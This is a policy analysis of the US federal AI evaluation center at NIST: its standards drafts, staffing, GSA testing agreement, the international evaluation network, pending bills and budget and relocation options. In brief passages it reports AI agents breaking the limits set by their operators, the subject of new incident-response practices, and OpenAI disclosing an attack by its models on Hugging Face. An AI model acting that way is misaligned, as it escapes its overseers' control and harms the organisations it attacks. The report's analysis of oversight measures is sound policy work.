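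A civilian institute can test several companies' unreleased models by the same method, consult people with secret knowledge, and publish what is safe to release, all without selling a model or needing a developer's business. The alternatives offer these advantages only separately. UK AISI comes close to combining them when ministers allow it to publish. The US center has the access and government-wide contacts, but as long as it can't publish on American models, the public gets little more from its tests of them than from tests by an intelligence agency.

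## What money and staff change in standards and international work

Standards work needs little computing power but requires the same few people for a long time. The US center's guidance on the misuse of powerful models reached a second draft in January 2025 and then stalled, while its later work on benchmarks and AI agents has moved faster. No public evidence shows that the 2025 departures from NIST caused the stall, and a change of priorities explains it better. The center's technical ideas are still influential abroad, although Britain now coordinates the network of institutes that the United States launched.

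### From measurement to standard

Most of NIST's AI documents are guidelines, though people often call them standards. Strictly, a standard is a document that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body, such as ISO, approves. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes standards from guidelines and presents much of the agency's own AI work as "pre-standardization". That work includes "zero drafts", early texts that NIST prepares with outside experts and offers to a standards body as a starting point.

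| Stage | What happens | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement research | Scientists look for a method that gives reliable results | Statistical methods for comparing 22 models |
| Draft guidance | A small team turns the method into instructions | Draft on benchmark tests, January 2026 |
| Public comment | Companies, researchers and advocacy groups send corrections | More than 600 responses on agent identity, 2026 |
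| Final text | The team settles the disagreements and publishes | Practices for AI incidents, October 2026 |
| Use | Buyers, regulators or standards bodies adopt the text | Help with testing AI tools for federal agencies |

The research can be narrow. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so one model may outscore another by luck. In its report AI 800-3, CAISI tested a statistical method that separates a model's ability from the difficulty of individual questions. On three common benchmarks, the method often measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques. Evaluators who use it are less likely to report a difference between two models that doesn't exist.

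Public comments can call for many different changes to a draft. When the center asked for views on its second misuse draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed the clearer limits on its scope but pointed out that the draft did not help developers prevent bias in their models. Researchers at Princeton University wanted the benchmark draft to make reliability, not just accuracy, a main objective of testing. The center has to decide whether to accept such requests, and accepting one may require new research and another round of comments.

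A voluntary practice can become hard to avoid when buyers write it into contracts or bank supervisors ask whether banks follow it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) therefore advised institutions to take part early in NIST's work on agents, before the results influence procurement and supervision. That influence isn't automatic. According to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026), the General Services Administration considered a clause on data rights and AI safeguards for its main supplier contracts, but its notice of the June 2026 update did not include one.

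### Where the staff time goes

Most of the cost of producing guidance is the time people spend reading, writing and negotiating. If a specialist spent one hour on each of the 600 responses on agent identity, reading them would take 15 working weeks. A second reader would double the staff time, and revising the text would add more.

Working with other agencies also takes time. The center wrote its ten incident practices with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover how developers can prepare for, detect, stop and report cases in which an AI agent breaks the limits its operators set. NIST held a workshop in May 2026, took feedback from a group in its AI consortium, and published the practices in October. Five months is quick for three agencies, and NIST's existing general framework for computer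 security incidents helped.

An institute can repeat a failed test run within days, and ten more attempts at the simulated network attack described earlier would cost up to about $1,200. But if the lead author of a draft leaves, the successor inherits the files and still has to work out why the team accepted some comments and rejected others, and which wording another agency agreed to only after a long argument.

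The delay can be longer in an international committee. Suppose the committee meets every six months, the post is empty for three months, and the successor needs another three to become useful. The institute will miss a meeting, or send someone who can't yet argue its case, and may have to wait six months for the next one. Under a hiring freeze, it may not be able to hire a successor. If it does hire one, that person doesn't inherit the role of editor or convener, because committees appoint people to those roles by name.

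NIST lost people of this kind in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that several senior specialists left in one round of departures, along with about ten other employees of its Computer Security Division. Nick Reese, a former homeland security official who worked on AI policy, expected industry to use significantly less NIST research.

These losses fell mainly outside the US center. In March 2026 NIST divided its AI work, including guidelines and standards, between the center and the Information Technology Laboratory. The center is instructed to "work with NIST staff" when it helps industry develop voluntary standards. The laboratory's loss of nearly a quarter of its staff could therefore harm standards more than the March 2025 dismissals, in which the center probably lost nobody.

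### Three products and their progress

The effects of funding and staffing have been uneven across three pieces of NIST's AI work. The misuse and benchmark guidance come from the center, while the agent identity project is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a separate unit that develops practical security guidance with companies.

| Step | Misuse risk (AI 800-1) | Benchmark tests (AI 800-2) | Agent identity |
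|---|---|---|---|
| First public text | July 2024 | January 30, 2026 | February 2026 |
| Comments closed | September 9, 2024 | March 31, 2026 | April 2, 2026 |
| Next text | January 15, 2025 | None by June 2026 | October 27, 2026 |
| Comments closed again | March 15, 2025 | – | – |
| Final text | None by June 2026 | None by June 2026 | Practice guide planned |

Work on the misuse guidance went quickly at first. CAISI says more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. About four months after the comment period closed, the center published an expanded version with a new appendix on ways to evaluate models.

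Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no further step after the second consultation on the guidelines closed in March 2025. Fifteen months later, the publications listed by NIST's center still did not include a final version.

The delay has more than one possible explanation. Five days after the second draft appeared, President Trump revoked the order that had called for such guidance. NIST dismissed its 73 probationary employees 12 days before the comment period closed, and the center received a new mandate in June. NIST has given no public reason for the delay, so staffing is only a possible cause.

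The center's later output makes a staff shortage a less likely explanation. In early 2026 it published the benchmark draft, the statistical report and a study of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. If it could start all of these, it could probably have finished a text already in its second draft. The center may have lost the people who wrote that text, but the president who wanted it had also left office.

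The center's draft guidance also shifted from how developers should manage misuse risk to how evaluators should measure what a model can do. NIST's benchmark draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. This fits the 2025 mandate's emphasis on measurement and sets no level of acceptable risk for companies. The center still works on misuse, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

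At the pace of the misuse guidance, a revised version of the benchmark draft would have been due in early August, so the draft was not clearly late when NIST's June list appeared. The center had also begun other drafts by November, including the one on measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. With few staff, work on a new draft leaves less time to revise an old one.

NIST has been most active on AI agents. In January 2026 the center published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking for information on how to secure them. On February 17 it launched NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Under the initiative, NIST supports industry-led standards, works with developers on shared protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and does its own research on security and on how to identify an agent. The National Science Foundation pays for some of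 the open-source protocol work, so NIST doesn't bear the full cost.

The center has also looked for obstacles in particular sectors. In one project, it asks people in health care, finance and education what they need to know before they can trust an agent, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Staff hope to turn what they learn from pilots and evaluations into papers and guidelines.

The identity project addresses the problem that when an agent uses an employee's password, the company may be unable to tell afterwards which of them deleted a file or approved a payment. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles for preventing this. Under these principles, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. It should have only the access it needs, for a limited time, and leave a record that it cannot alter.

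NIST admits that current technology and standards do not fully meet all ten of its principles for AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. It plans to run demonstrations in companies and consumer services, then produce a detailed practice guide. It also plans to pass its findings to standards bodies.

This project advanced despite heavy staff losses elsewhere in NIST, which is good evidence that leaders can protect a priority. The losses may still have done harm, but nobody has counted the projects that received less attention. None of the three products is yet a standard as NIST defines the term.

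### Testing AI tools for federal agencies

The center took on another job on March 18, 2026, when it signed an agreement with GSA, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. GSA runs USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. The agreement commits the center to helping GSA and its partner agencies test whether these systems are capable, secure and useful in everyday work (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026).

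GSA expects the center to supply software tools and advice on methods, including how to choose a benchmark and interpret its results. The two bodies will also run tests in real federal workflows and write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST says agencies will also get tools for measuring a system's performance after they start using it, so the work could continue long after a purchase.

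Both agencies announced the agreement without mentioning any payment. It is a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what two agencies intend to do and leaves any transfer of money to a separate agreement. There is no public evidence that the center received new money for the work.

The center may have used its Technology Modernization Fund loan, which was meant partly for such work. But the loan ended in September 2026, and the two agencies announced no end date for the agreement. If the work takes two full-time staff, it would cost the center about $700,000 a year by IFP's estimate, or 7% of its $10 million appropriation.

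GSA could pay for some of this later. Its FY2027 budget documents showed that USAi had 15 pilot agencies and a waiting list, and GSA planned to start charging agencies for the platform that year, according to GovWin IQ. The plans, as GovWin IQ describes them, don't give the center a share of the income.

The agreement still gives the center a large first user for its methods and lets its staff see how AI systems perform in ordinary offices, which a laboratory benchmark can't show. If GSA makes good test results a condition of purchase, companies will have a commercial reason to follow guidance that no law requires. But staff who help an agency choose a writing assistant have less time to test whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

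Smith reports that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center 17 tasks, about one for each technical specialist its budget can support.

### The international network

The United States also took the lead in bringing the institutes together. Commerce Secretary Raimondo announced an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

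In July 2025 members carried out a joint exercise on testing AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the work on cybersecurity. They were more interested in comparing test methods than in ranking models, because small differences in setup can change how an agent performs. The participants named in the joint report came from all nine members other than the United States. The U.S. center had received its new name and mandate only the month before, which may explain its absence, but so may a lack of staff or interest.

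Five months later, the center hosted the members in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. After that meeting the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government also announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would coordinate the network.

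*Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that the network's new name reflected a "re-focus" of its priorities. The change suited the American administration, which had removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June, but it is weak evidence of American pressure because Britain had done the same in February.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight broad points on which the members agreed. Evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the result is. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili or Korean. The members did not settle what an evaluator short of money, time or staff should test first, or how much to reveal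 about tests for dangerous abilities.

UK AISI described this work in terms of trust and a shared understanding of AI systems. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) instead said the center took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It also claimed that the consensus reflected many of the center's own efforts, including its benchmark draft.

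The network's next publication supports that claim. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators. The guide names the American draft as the most notable work it builds on. It takes three principles of test design from the draft: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. It also refers readers to the draft for more detail on agents and on choosing benchmarks.

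Other members also influenced the guide. It recommends test software from Britain and Singapore, and a Singaporean manual for testing applications. It uses the term "capability elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model, while the American draft uses "performance optimisation".

The United States has therefore kept a good deal of technical influence, but it has given up the coordinating role, so Britain can now organise the work and lead the drafting. UK AISI can spare staff for this more easily than the smaller US center, though nobody has reported that the center's size caused the change. The change may also be temporary, since UK AISI describes its role as being for 2026.

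The guide also relies on a text that was still a first draft. If the center changes the final version substantially, evaluators could end up with conflicting advice that someone would have to reconcile. If the American authors who know both documents are still in their jobs, they would be the obvious people to do it.

### Who would write the standards instead

Supporters of a larger center warn that a weak one would leave AI standards to Europe, China or industry. They are right that countries that send well-prepared experts to every standards meeting shape the text, which absent countries then have to accept. FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) presents the agent initiative as part of the competition over standards, and the center's current instructions include helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

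But even if the center is weak, the United States is still represented at ISO by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, and American companies and other NIST staff supply many of the experts. There is no documented case of China or Europe taking over an AI standard because the US center was short of staff. The network is unlikely to provide such a case, since China is not a member.

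Europe's influence comes mainly from its law. The EU's code of practice requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the result has the cause the evaluator thinks it has) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). Companies that sell in Europe will take these requirements seriously whatever the size of the American center. A well-staffed center could still influence what the requirements mean in practice, because developers need an accepted method for showing that a test is valid. The American benchmark draft is an attempt to supply such a method.

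American policy already lets companies lead on standards, since the agent initiative's first aim is to support industry-led ones. The risk is that a few large developers will choose methods that suit their own products, with no public body involved that has tested those products and can object.

The opposite claim is that industry and the existing standards bodies can manage without the center. Much useful guidance comes from elsewhere. The network's guide refers readers to other sources for subjects it does not cover fully, including a METR protocol for testing agents, advice from the research organisation RAND on studies of human uplift, and several academic papers. Agent identity also supports this view, because companies already have identity standards to extend and a strong commercial interest in making them work.

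Many companies nevertheless want NIST involved. In a keynote at an ANSI summit, NIST's Schlenoff quoted the wireless industry association CTIA, which praised the approach that NIST's AI work illustrates, and the software company Salesforce, which wanted businesses to be able to demonstrate their efforts on trusted AI through a body like NIST. The software company Workday and a software trade association also signed the ARI letter, which called NIST "trusted and impartial" and asked Congress for more money. NIST chose the quotations in the keynote, and the letter's purpose was to win funding, so neither is a fair sample of industry opinion, but they do show that some companies think a neutral public body helps them sell AI.

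Neutrality matters most when a test has to stay secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a program that tests AI models on data their developers have never seen, starting with models that interpret both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A developer can't credibly run a blind test on its own model. A private laboratory could, but it would have to convince each developer that its competitors weren't paying for better treatment.

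IFP argues that some questions about AI go unanswered because there is no market incentive to pay for the answers. The argument is convincing for misuse. Good guidance on misuse draws on tests of unreleased models and secret knowledge of weapons, and a standards committee normally has access to neither. Developers have the models, but each would be helping to write rules for its own conduct. The center has both kinds of access, but its guidance on misuse has gone longer without a final version than its guidance on any other subject.

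## Proposals to enlarge, move or secure the US center

Members of both parties have proposed laws that would make the US center permanent and give it more money. The most ambitious would authorize $100 million a year, ten times the current appropriation. The bill that has advanced furthest would authorize $20 million. It left a House committee in June 2026 but had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

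| Bill | Main changes for the center | Location | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Legal basis for five years, $20 million a year authorized, up to 15 experts on special pay | NIST | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million a year authorized for three years, licensing of private auditors | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Sponsors released it on June 4, then split it into 11 bills |
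| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Legal basis, special hiring powers until 2035 | NIST | Four senators introduced it on February 26 |

Another House bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 8516, would also establish the center by law, as part of a much wider AI package.

### The House bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House, 2026) on June 18 with three other Republicans and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. A week later the House Science Committee took up a rewritten text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The substitute would give the body its fourth name, the "Center for AI Security and Innovation," and require the Commerce Secretary to establish it inside NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months.

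The center has no statute of its own, and this bill would stop a secretary from closing it or moving it out of NIST. But the protection would expire five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

The center already does most of the listed duties, including voluntary testing agreements, evaluations of American and foreign systems, and support for NIST's laboratories on standards. The director's position in government would change more. The director would join any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, probably including the Super Intelligence Force, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Attending would not guarantee influence, but officials would find it harder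 to decide about a model without hearing the test results.

The bill does less to protect the center's freedom to report its findings. The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so officials could still tell the center to withhold them, as they reportedly did in June. The center also could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent. A developer might argue that this restriction covers test results for an unreleased model, because the center could obtain them only through access the developer provided.

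The center could pay up to 15 specialists as much as the vice president's salary, well above the top of the ordinary federal scale. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for about 57 people, so roughly a quarter could receive special pay. The limit is loosely worded, because it applies to appointments "under this subsection", and the subsection also covers ordinary employees. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as a cap on "critical technical experts", which is probably what the drafters meant.

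During the June 25 session, the committee added three subjects to the center's work without adding money for them: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and trends in AI systems that do AI research.

### Why the House bill stops at $20 million

FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer, citing two unnamed sources, wrote that a spending rule had blocked such amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

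The committee record supports FedScoop's account. The House Science Committee lists amendment 074, which would have increased the center's authorization to $100 million, as withdrawn by Obernolte. *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, from the committee's Democratic minority, describes it as "offered and withdrawn". Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew one that would have authorized appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans", which probably referred to the center's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund.

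A spending rule may explain why Obernolte withdrew his amendment. According to Transformer, House appropriators had capped the center's funding at $20 million, and the rule kept bills from authorizing more. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, seemed to have a similar obstacle in mind. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he supported a higher figure, perhaps higher than the amendments proposed, but wanted to authorize the center in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". House leaders decide which bills reach the floor and can refuse to schedule one that breaks their spending rules.

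But Babin did not name a rule, and Obernolte gave a different reason. He called $20 million "insufficient" but said that nobody yet knew how much the center needed, and he expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the floor. The source of the ceiling is also unclear, since the appropriations committee set aside only up to $15 million for the center in FY2027. The sponsors probably chose $20 million as the most they could take to the floor without a fight, and used the amendment to put a higher figure on record.

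The bill to strengthen the center would authorize $20 million, less than the president requested. The committee's briefing for a July hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), puts his request for FY2027 at $27 million. House rules let members object to appropriations above an authorized amount, though the House often waives them. The objection would be hard to use here, because the center's share normally appears in a committee statement and not in the appropriations act. But if the bill passed, appropriators who wanted to refuse the $27 million could cite the lower authorization.

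### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed the higher figure three weeks before the committee met. Their discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would authorize $100 million a year for the center from FY2027 to FY2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also allow salaries above the usual government limits, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

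The draft would make the center a separate part of the Commerce Department and give it some regulatory duties. The center would license and supervise private auditors, known as independent verification organizations. The largest developers would have to be audited by one of these organizations twice a year, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers that break the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). But Transformer notes that developers would not have to carry out the auditors' recommendations.

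This would give the center direct power over the auditors but only indirect influence over developers. The center could reject an auditor that lacked the skill to find dangerous capabilities or depended too heavily on a single client. Part of the $100 million would have to pay for lawyers and examiners to judge applications and investigate complaints, which the center does not do today.

The draft lost support mainly because of a different provision, which would override state laws on how companies develop AI models for a three-year period but leave states free to regulate how people use them. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labor groups objected. Foushee and fellow Democrats Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, 2026) that the draft "does not meet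 the enormity of the moment". Two weeks later, Foushee nevertheless sponsored the bill to codify the center, which suggests that the center has broader support than the draft as a whole.

The lawmakers then divided the draft into 11 bills for different committees. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the audit rules and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the act in November. He also said that Congress could recombine the bills for a floor vote in December. A single bill would need fewer floor votes, but if it included the limits on state law, the center could lose Democratic support that it had on its own.

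### The Senate bill

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has two Democratic sponsors, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republican sponsors, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. It covers much more than the center, including prize competitions, public datasets for AI research and cooperation with allied countries on standards. MeriTalk reports that it would also require NIST to develop ways to detect synthetic content and to test AI systems by attacking and defending them.

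The Senate bill would extend NIST's special power to hire technical experts, which is due to lapse in 2027, through 2035, according to a summary by Congress.wiki. This is the most useful provision for the center's staffing because it would let NIST plan recruitment eight years further ahead, while the House bill would allow higher pay for a few people. One law could include both provisions. The Senate bill also requires audits of temporary fellows from outside government, which would address some of their conflicts of interest.

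As of May, Congress.wiki listed no action on the bill since its introduction. A 2024 version passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote but did not advance further. Ted Cruz, who blocked it, chairs the committee until January.

### What $84 million would pay for

IFP makes the most detailed case for a larger budget. It grouped the tasks the administration has given the center into four kinds of work and estimated the cost of each, for a total of "up to" $84 million a year. It also described a limited version for $26 million. The staff numbers below are each cost divided by IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee.

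| Work | Cost per year | Approximate staff | What a limited center could not do, or could do only in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 | Joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; AI hackathons |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | Anything beyond basic tests and baseline standards |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 | Frequent tests on many subjects; advice on what intelligence agencies should collect |
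| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 | Standards for responding to AI incidents; protection of AI companies' secrets |
| Total | $52.0 million | About 150 | |

The four lines add up to $32 million less than the total. IFP attributes the difference to support staff, overhead, contracts and computing, and gives a ratio or percentage for each. If the four lines cover only technical and policy staff, adding these costs brings the total to between $74 million and $79 million.

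| Step | One support employee per ten others | One per six |
|---|---|---|
| Four lines of work | $52.0 million | $52.0 million |
| Add support staff | $57.2 million | $60.7 million |
| Add 10% for overhead | $62.9 million | $66.7 million |
| Add 10% for contracts and 8% for computing | $74.2 million | $78.7 million |

The stated percentages do not account for the remaining $5 million to $10 million, although IFP gives its full calculation in a separate spreadsheet. The $350,000 per employee also already includes NIST's internal running costs, so the extra 10% for overhead may count some of them twice. Without that 10%, the total would be $67 million to $72 million.

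IFP's allowance for computing, on the other hand, looks too low. It is 8%, or about $5 million a year, and running the long programming test described earlier on ten models could use up to $2.4 million of that. IFP also expects much of the research on hidden features in models to happen outside government, and calls its staffing estimates conservative. The tasks therefore justify a budget several times the present one, but $70 million would be about as easy to defend as $84 million.

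A larger uncertainty is whether the center needs to do everything on the list. Much of the list comes from the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which, as IFP acknowledges, only recommends these steps to agencies. Congress could leave some of the work to NIST's laboratories or to other agencies. The $100 million in the draft law would also cover licensing auditors, which is not on IFP's list, so IFP's estimate does not show that $100 million is the right amount.

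The center would also need time to spend such a sum well. IFP's plan implies about 150 technical and policy employees, while the center now has around 30 people in all. NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI money in FY2025. A budget that rose over three or four years would give the center time to recruit and train people and let Congress check the results before each increase.

### Where the center could go

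The House bill would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the center to another agency in the department or make it an agency of its own. The study would not cover a move to another department. But according to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have considered moving it to Energy, State or Defense, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

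The table compares the options. The entries on trust and independence are inferences from what each department does.

| Location | Mission | Secure facilities | Developers' trust | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement and standards | Agreements allow classified tests, with help from other agencies | Good, with five developers already under agreement | No regulatory interest, but the secretary controls it |
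| Elsewhere in Commerce | Trade, growth and export controls | Depends on the office | Weaker if it joins the office that controls exports | More visible, but closer to the secretary |
| Energy | Energy, science and nuclear weapons | Classified laboratories and supercomputers | Fairly good, since AI companies already have a supercomputing agreement with it | Secrecy could limit publication |
| State | Diplomacy | Secure communications, but no comparable laboratories | Little experience of testing models | Findings could become bargaining points |
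| Defense | Military operations | Extensive | Mixed, since it also buys AI systems | Secrecy and military needs could shape the work |

Among the other departments, the Department of Energy has the strongest case for housing the center. Its laboratories could help with tests that involve nuclear secrets, and its computers could reduce one of the center's main costs. But the center could get much of this help through an agreement with the department, without moving there. NIST's advantage would be harder for another department to reproduce, because developers share unreleased models partly on the understanding that the testers neither regulate the developers nor buy their products.

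Making the center a separate agency inside Commerce would avoid most of the problems of moving it to another department. Its director could deal directly with the secretary and would not have to compete with NIST's laboratories for money. But the center would have to pay for more of its own administration and would lose easy access to NIST's specialists in biology and cybersecurity.

Moving the center might not give it more influence either. It seems to have had little effect on the June export controls, although its own department formally imposed them. The House bill would give the center's director a seat in White House discussions, which addresses this problem more directly and would not require staff to change employers.

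### Money from other sources

The executive branch could enlarge the center without a new law. The Commerce Department could move money within NIST's laboratory account or use its Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which IFP says typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund is for one-time costs, so it suits buying computers or building a new set of tests. It would be a poor way to pay permanent staff, who would face the same problem as when the technology loan ended.

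IFP regards borrowed staff and the sale of evaluations to other agencies as stopgaps that would not support even its limited version.

The proposed EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects while Congress continued to fund the core work. This would make recruitment more flexible, but a developer could end up paying for the fellowship of someone who tests its models. A ban on gifts from companies under evaluation, or a common pool whose donors could not choose projects, would reduce that risk.

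The center could also charge AI developers. The Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies to review their applications, but those companies need approval before they can sell a drug. AI developers do not need the center's approval, so they could avoid a fee by refusing the test. Congress would have to make testing compulsory or charge every large developer, whether or not the center tested its models. It would also have to let the center keep the money, since federal agencies must normally pay what they collect into the Treasury.

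If the five developers with agreements shared IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year. A charge set by law would protect the center's independence better than gifts or negotiated payments, because no company could reduce its share after an unfavorable report. In return, AI developers would probably ask for limits on how long a test could take, just as drug makers negotiate review deadlines with the government when Congress renews their fees. The House bill contains no such charge.

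### The case for growth

People who disagree about much else in AI policy support the center. Lofgren (2026) called the House bill "critical legislation" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, and she later said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Obernolte, who argues for continuity, told a hearing in January that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency for the same work, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

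Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also supported a permanent center at that hearing but wanted it to focus on standards. In July he told the same committee that testing required more resources. The July hearing took place in the week that OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Obernolte told the committee that the attack showed how urgent the center's work was, FedScoop reported.

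The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI has its own reasons, though, to prefer a tester without power over releases.

IFP bases its argument on events in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much more capable of cyber-attacks than earlier models. The White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an urgent meeting. Weeks later, CISA still had no access to Mythos. These events show that the government was poorly prepared, but CISA lacked access because of poor coordination, which a larger testing staff might not have prevented. The case for enlarging the center is stronger for its own work, such as testing more models on more subjects.

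### The case for caution

Some opponents fear that a larger center would become a regulator. The House bill addresses much of this concern. It gives the director no power to make or enforce rules, and it bars federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gives the center to regulate the company's related activities. A regulator therefore could not act on a serious weakness if it knew of it only from such information. This restriction is in tension with Obernolte's own argument in January that the center's evaluations are essential to a "regulatory toolbox" for other agencies, since those agencies could use the center's methods but not what a developer had told it. The fear of regulation has more basis in the Great American AI Act, because a company that must hire a licensed auditor is no longer in a purely voluntary system.

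The opposite concern is that industry would capture the center. With a bigger budget, the center would rely less on borrowed staff and free computing, but it would still depend on developers for access to their models. The House bill would strengthen the developers' position by letting them veto the publication of their information. Congress could limit the veto to trade secrets and security details, and require the center to publish at least a summary of each test once the model is on sale.

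Duplication is a more immediate problem. Under the June executive order, other agencies already design classified cyber tests and decide which models the tests cover. The House bill would have the center write its own definition of a "covered artificial intelligence system", in coordination with CISA, the director of national intelligence and others. Developers could then face two definitions and two sets of tests. The bill includes an instruction to avoid unnecessary duplication of NIST's other AI work but does not mention the order's tests. A simple division would leave classified cyber tests to the security agencies and give the center biological and chemical risks, unclassified tests and public methods. Without such a division, part of a larger budget could go to work that another agency is already doing.

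Even a well-funded center could be unable to make anyone act on a serious danger it found. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, told Transformer that under the House bill the center could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Developers could still refuse a test or release a model after a bad result.

Some proposals would change that without relying on the center. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory third-party testing, as Lau and colleagues report. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, and progressives envisioned a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Mandatory rules would require the same testing skills, so funding the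 center's staff now would still be useful if Congress later gave another body the power to act.
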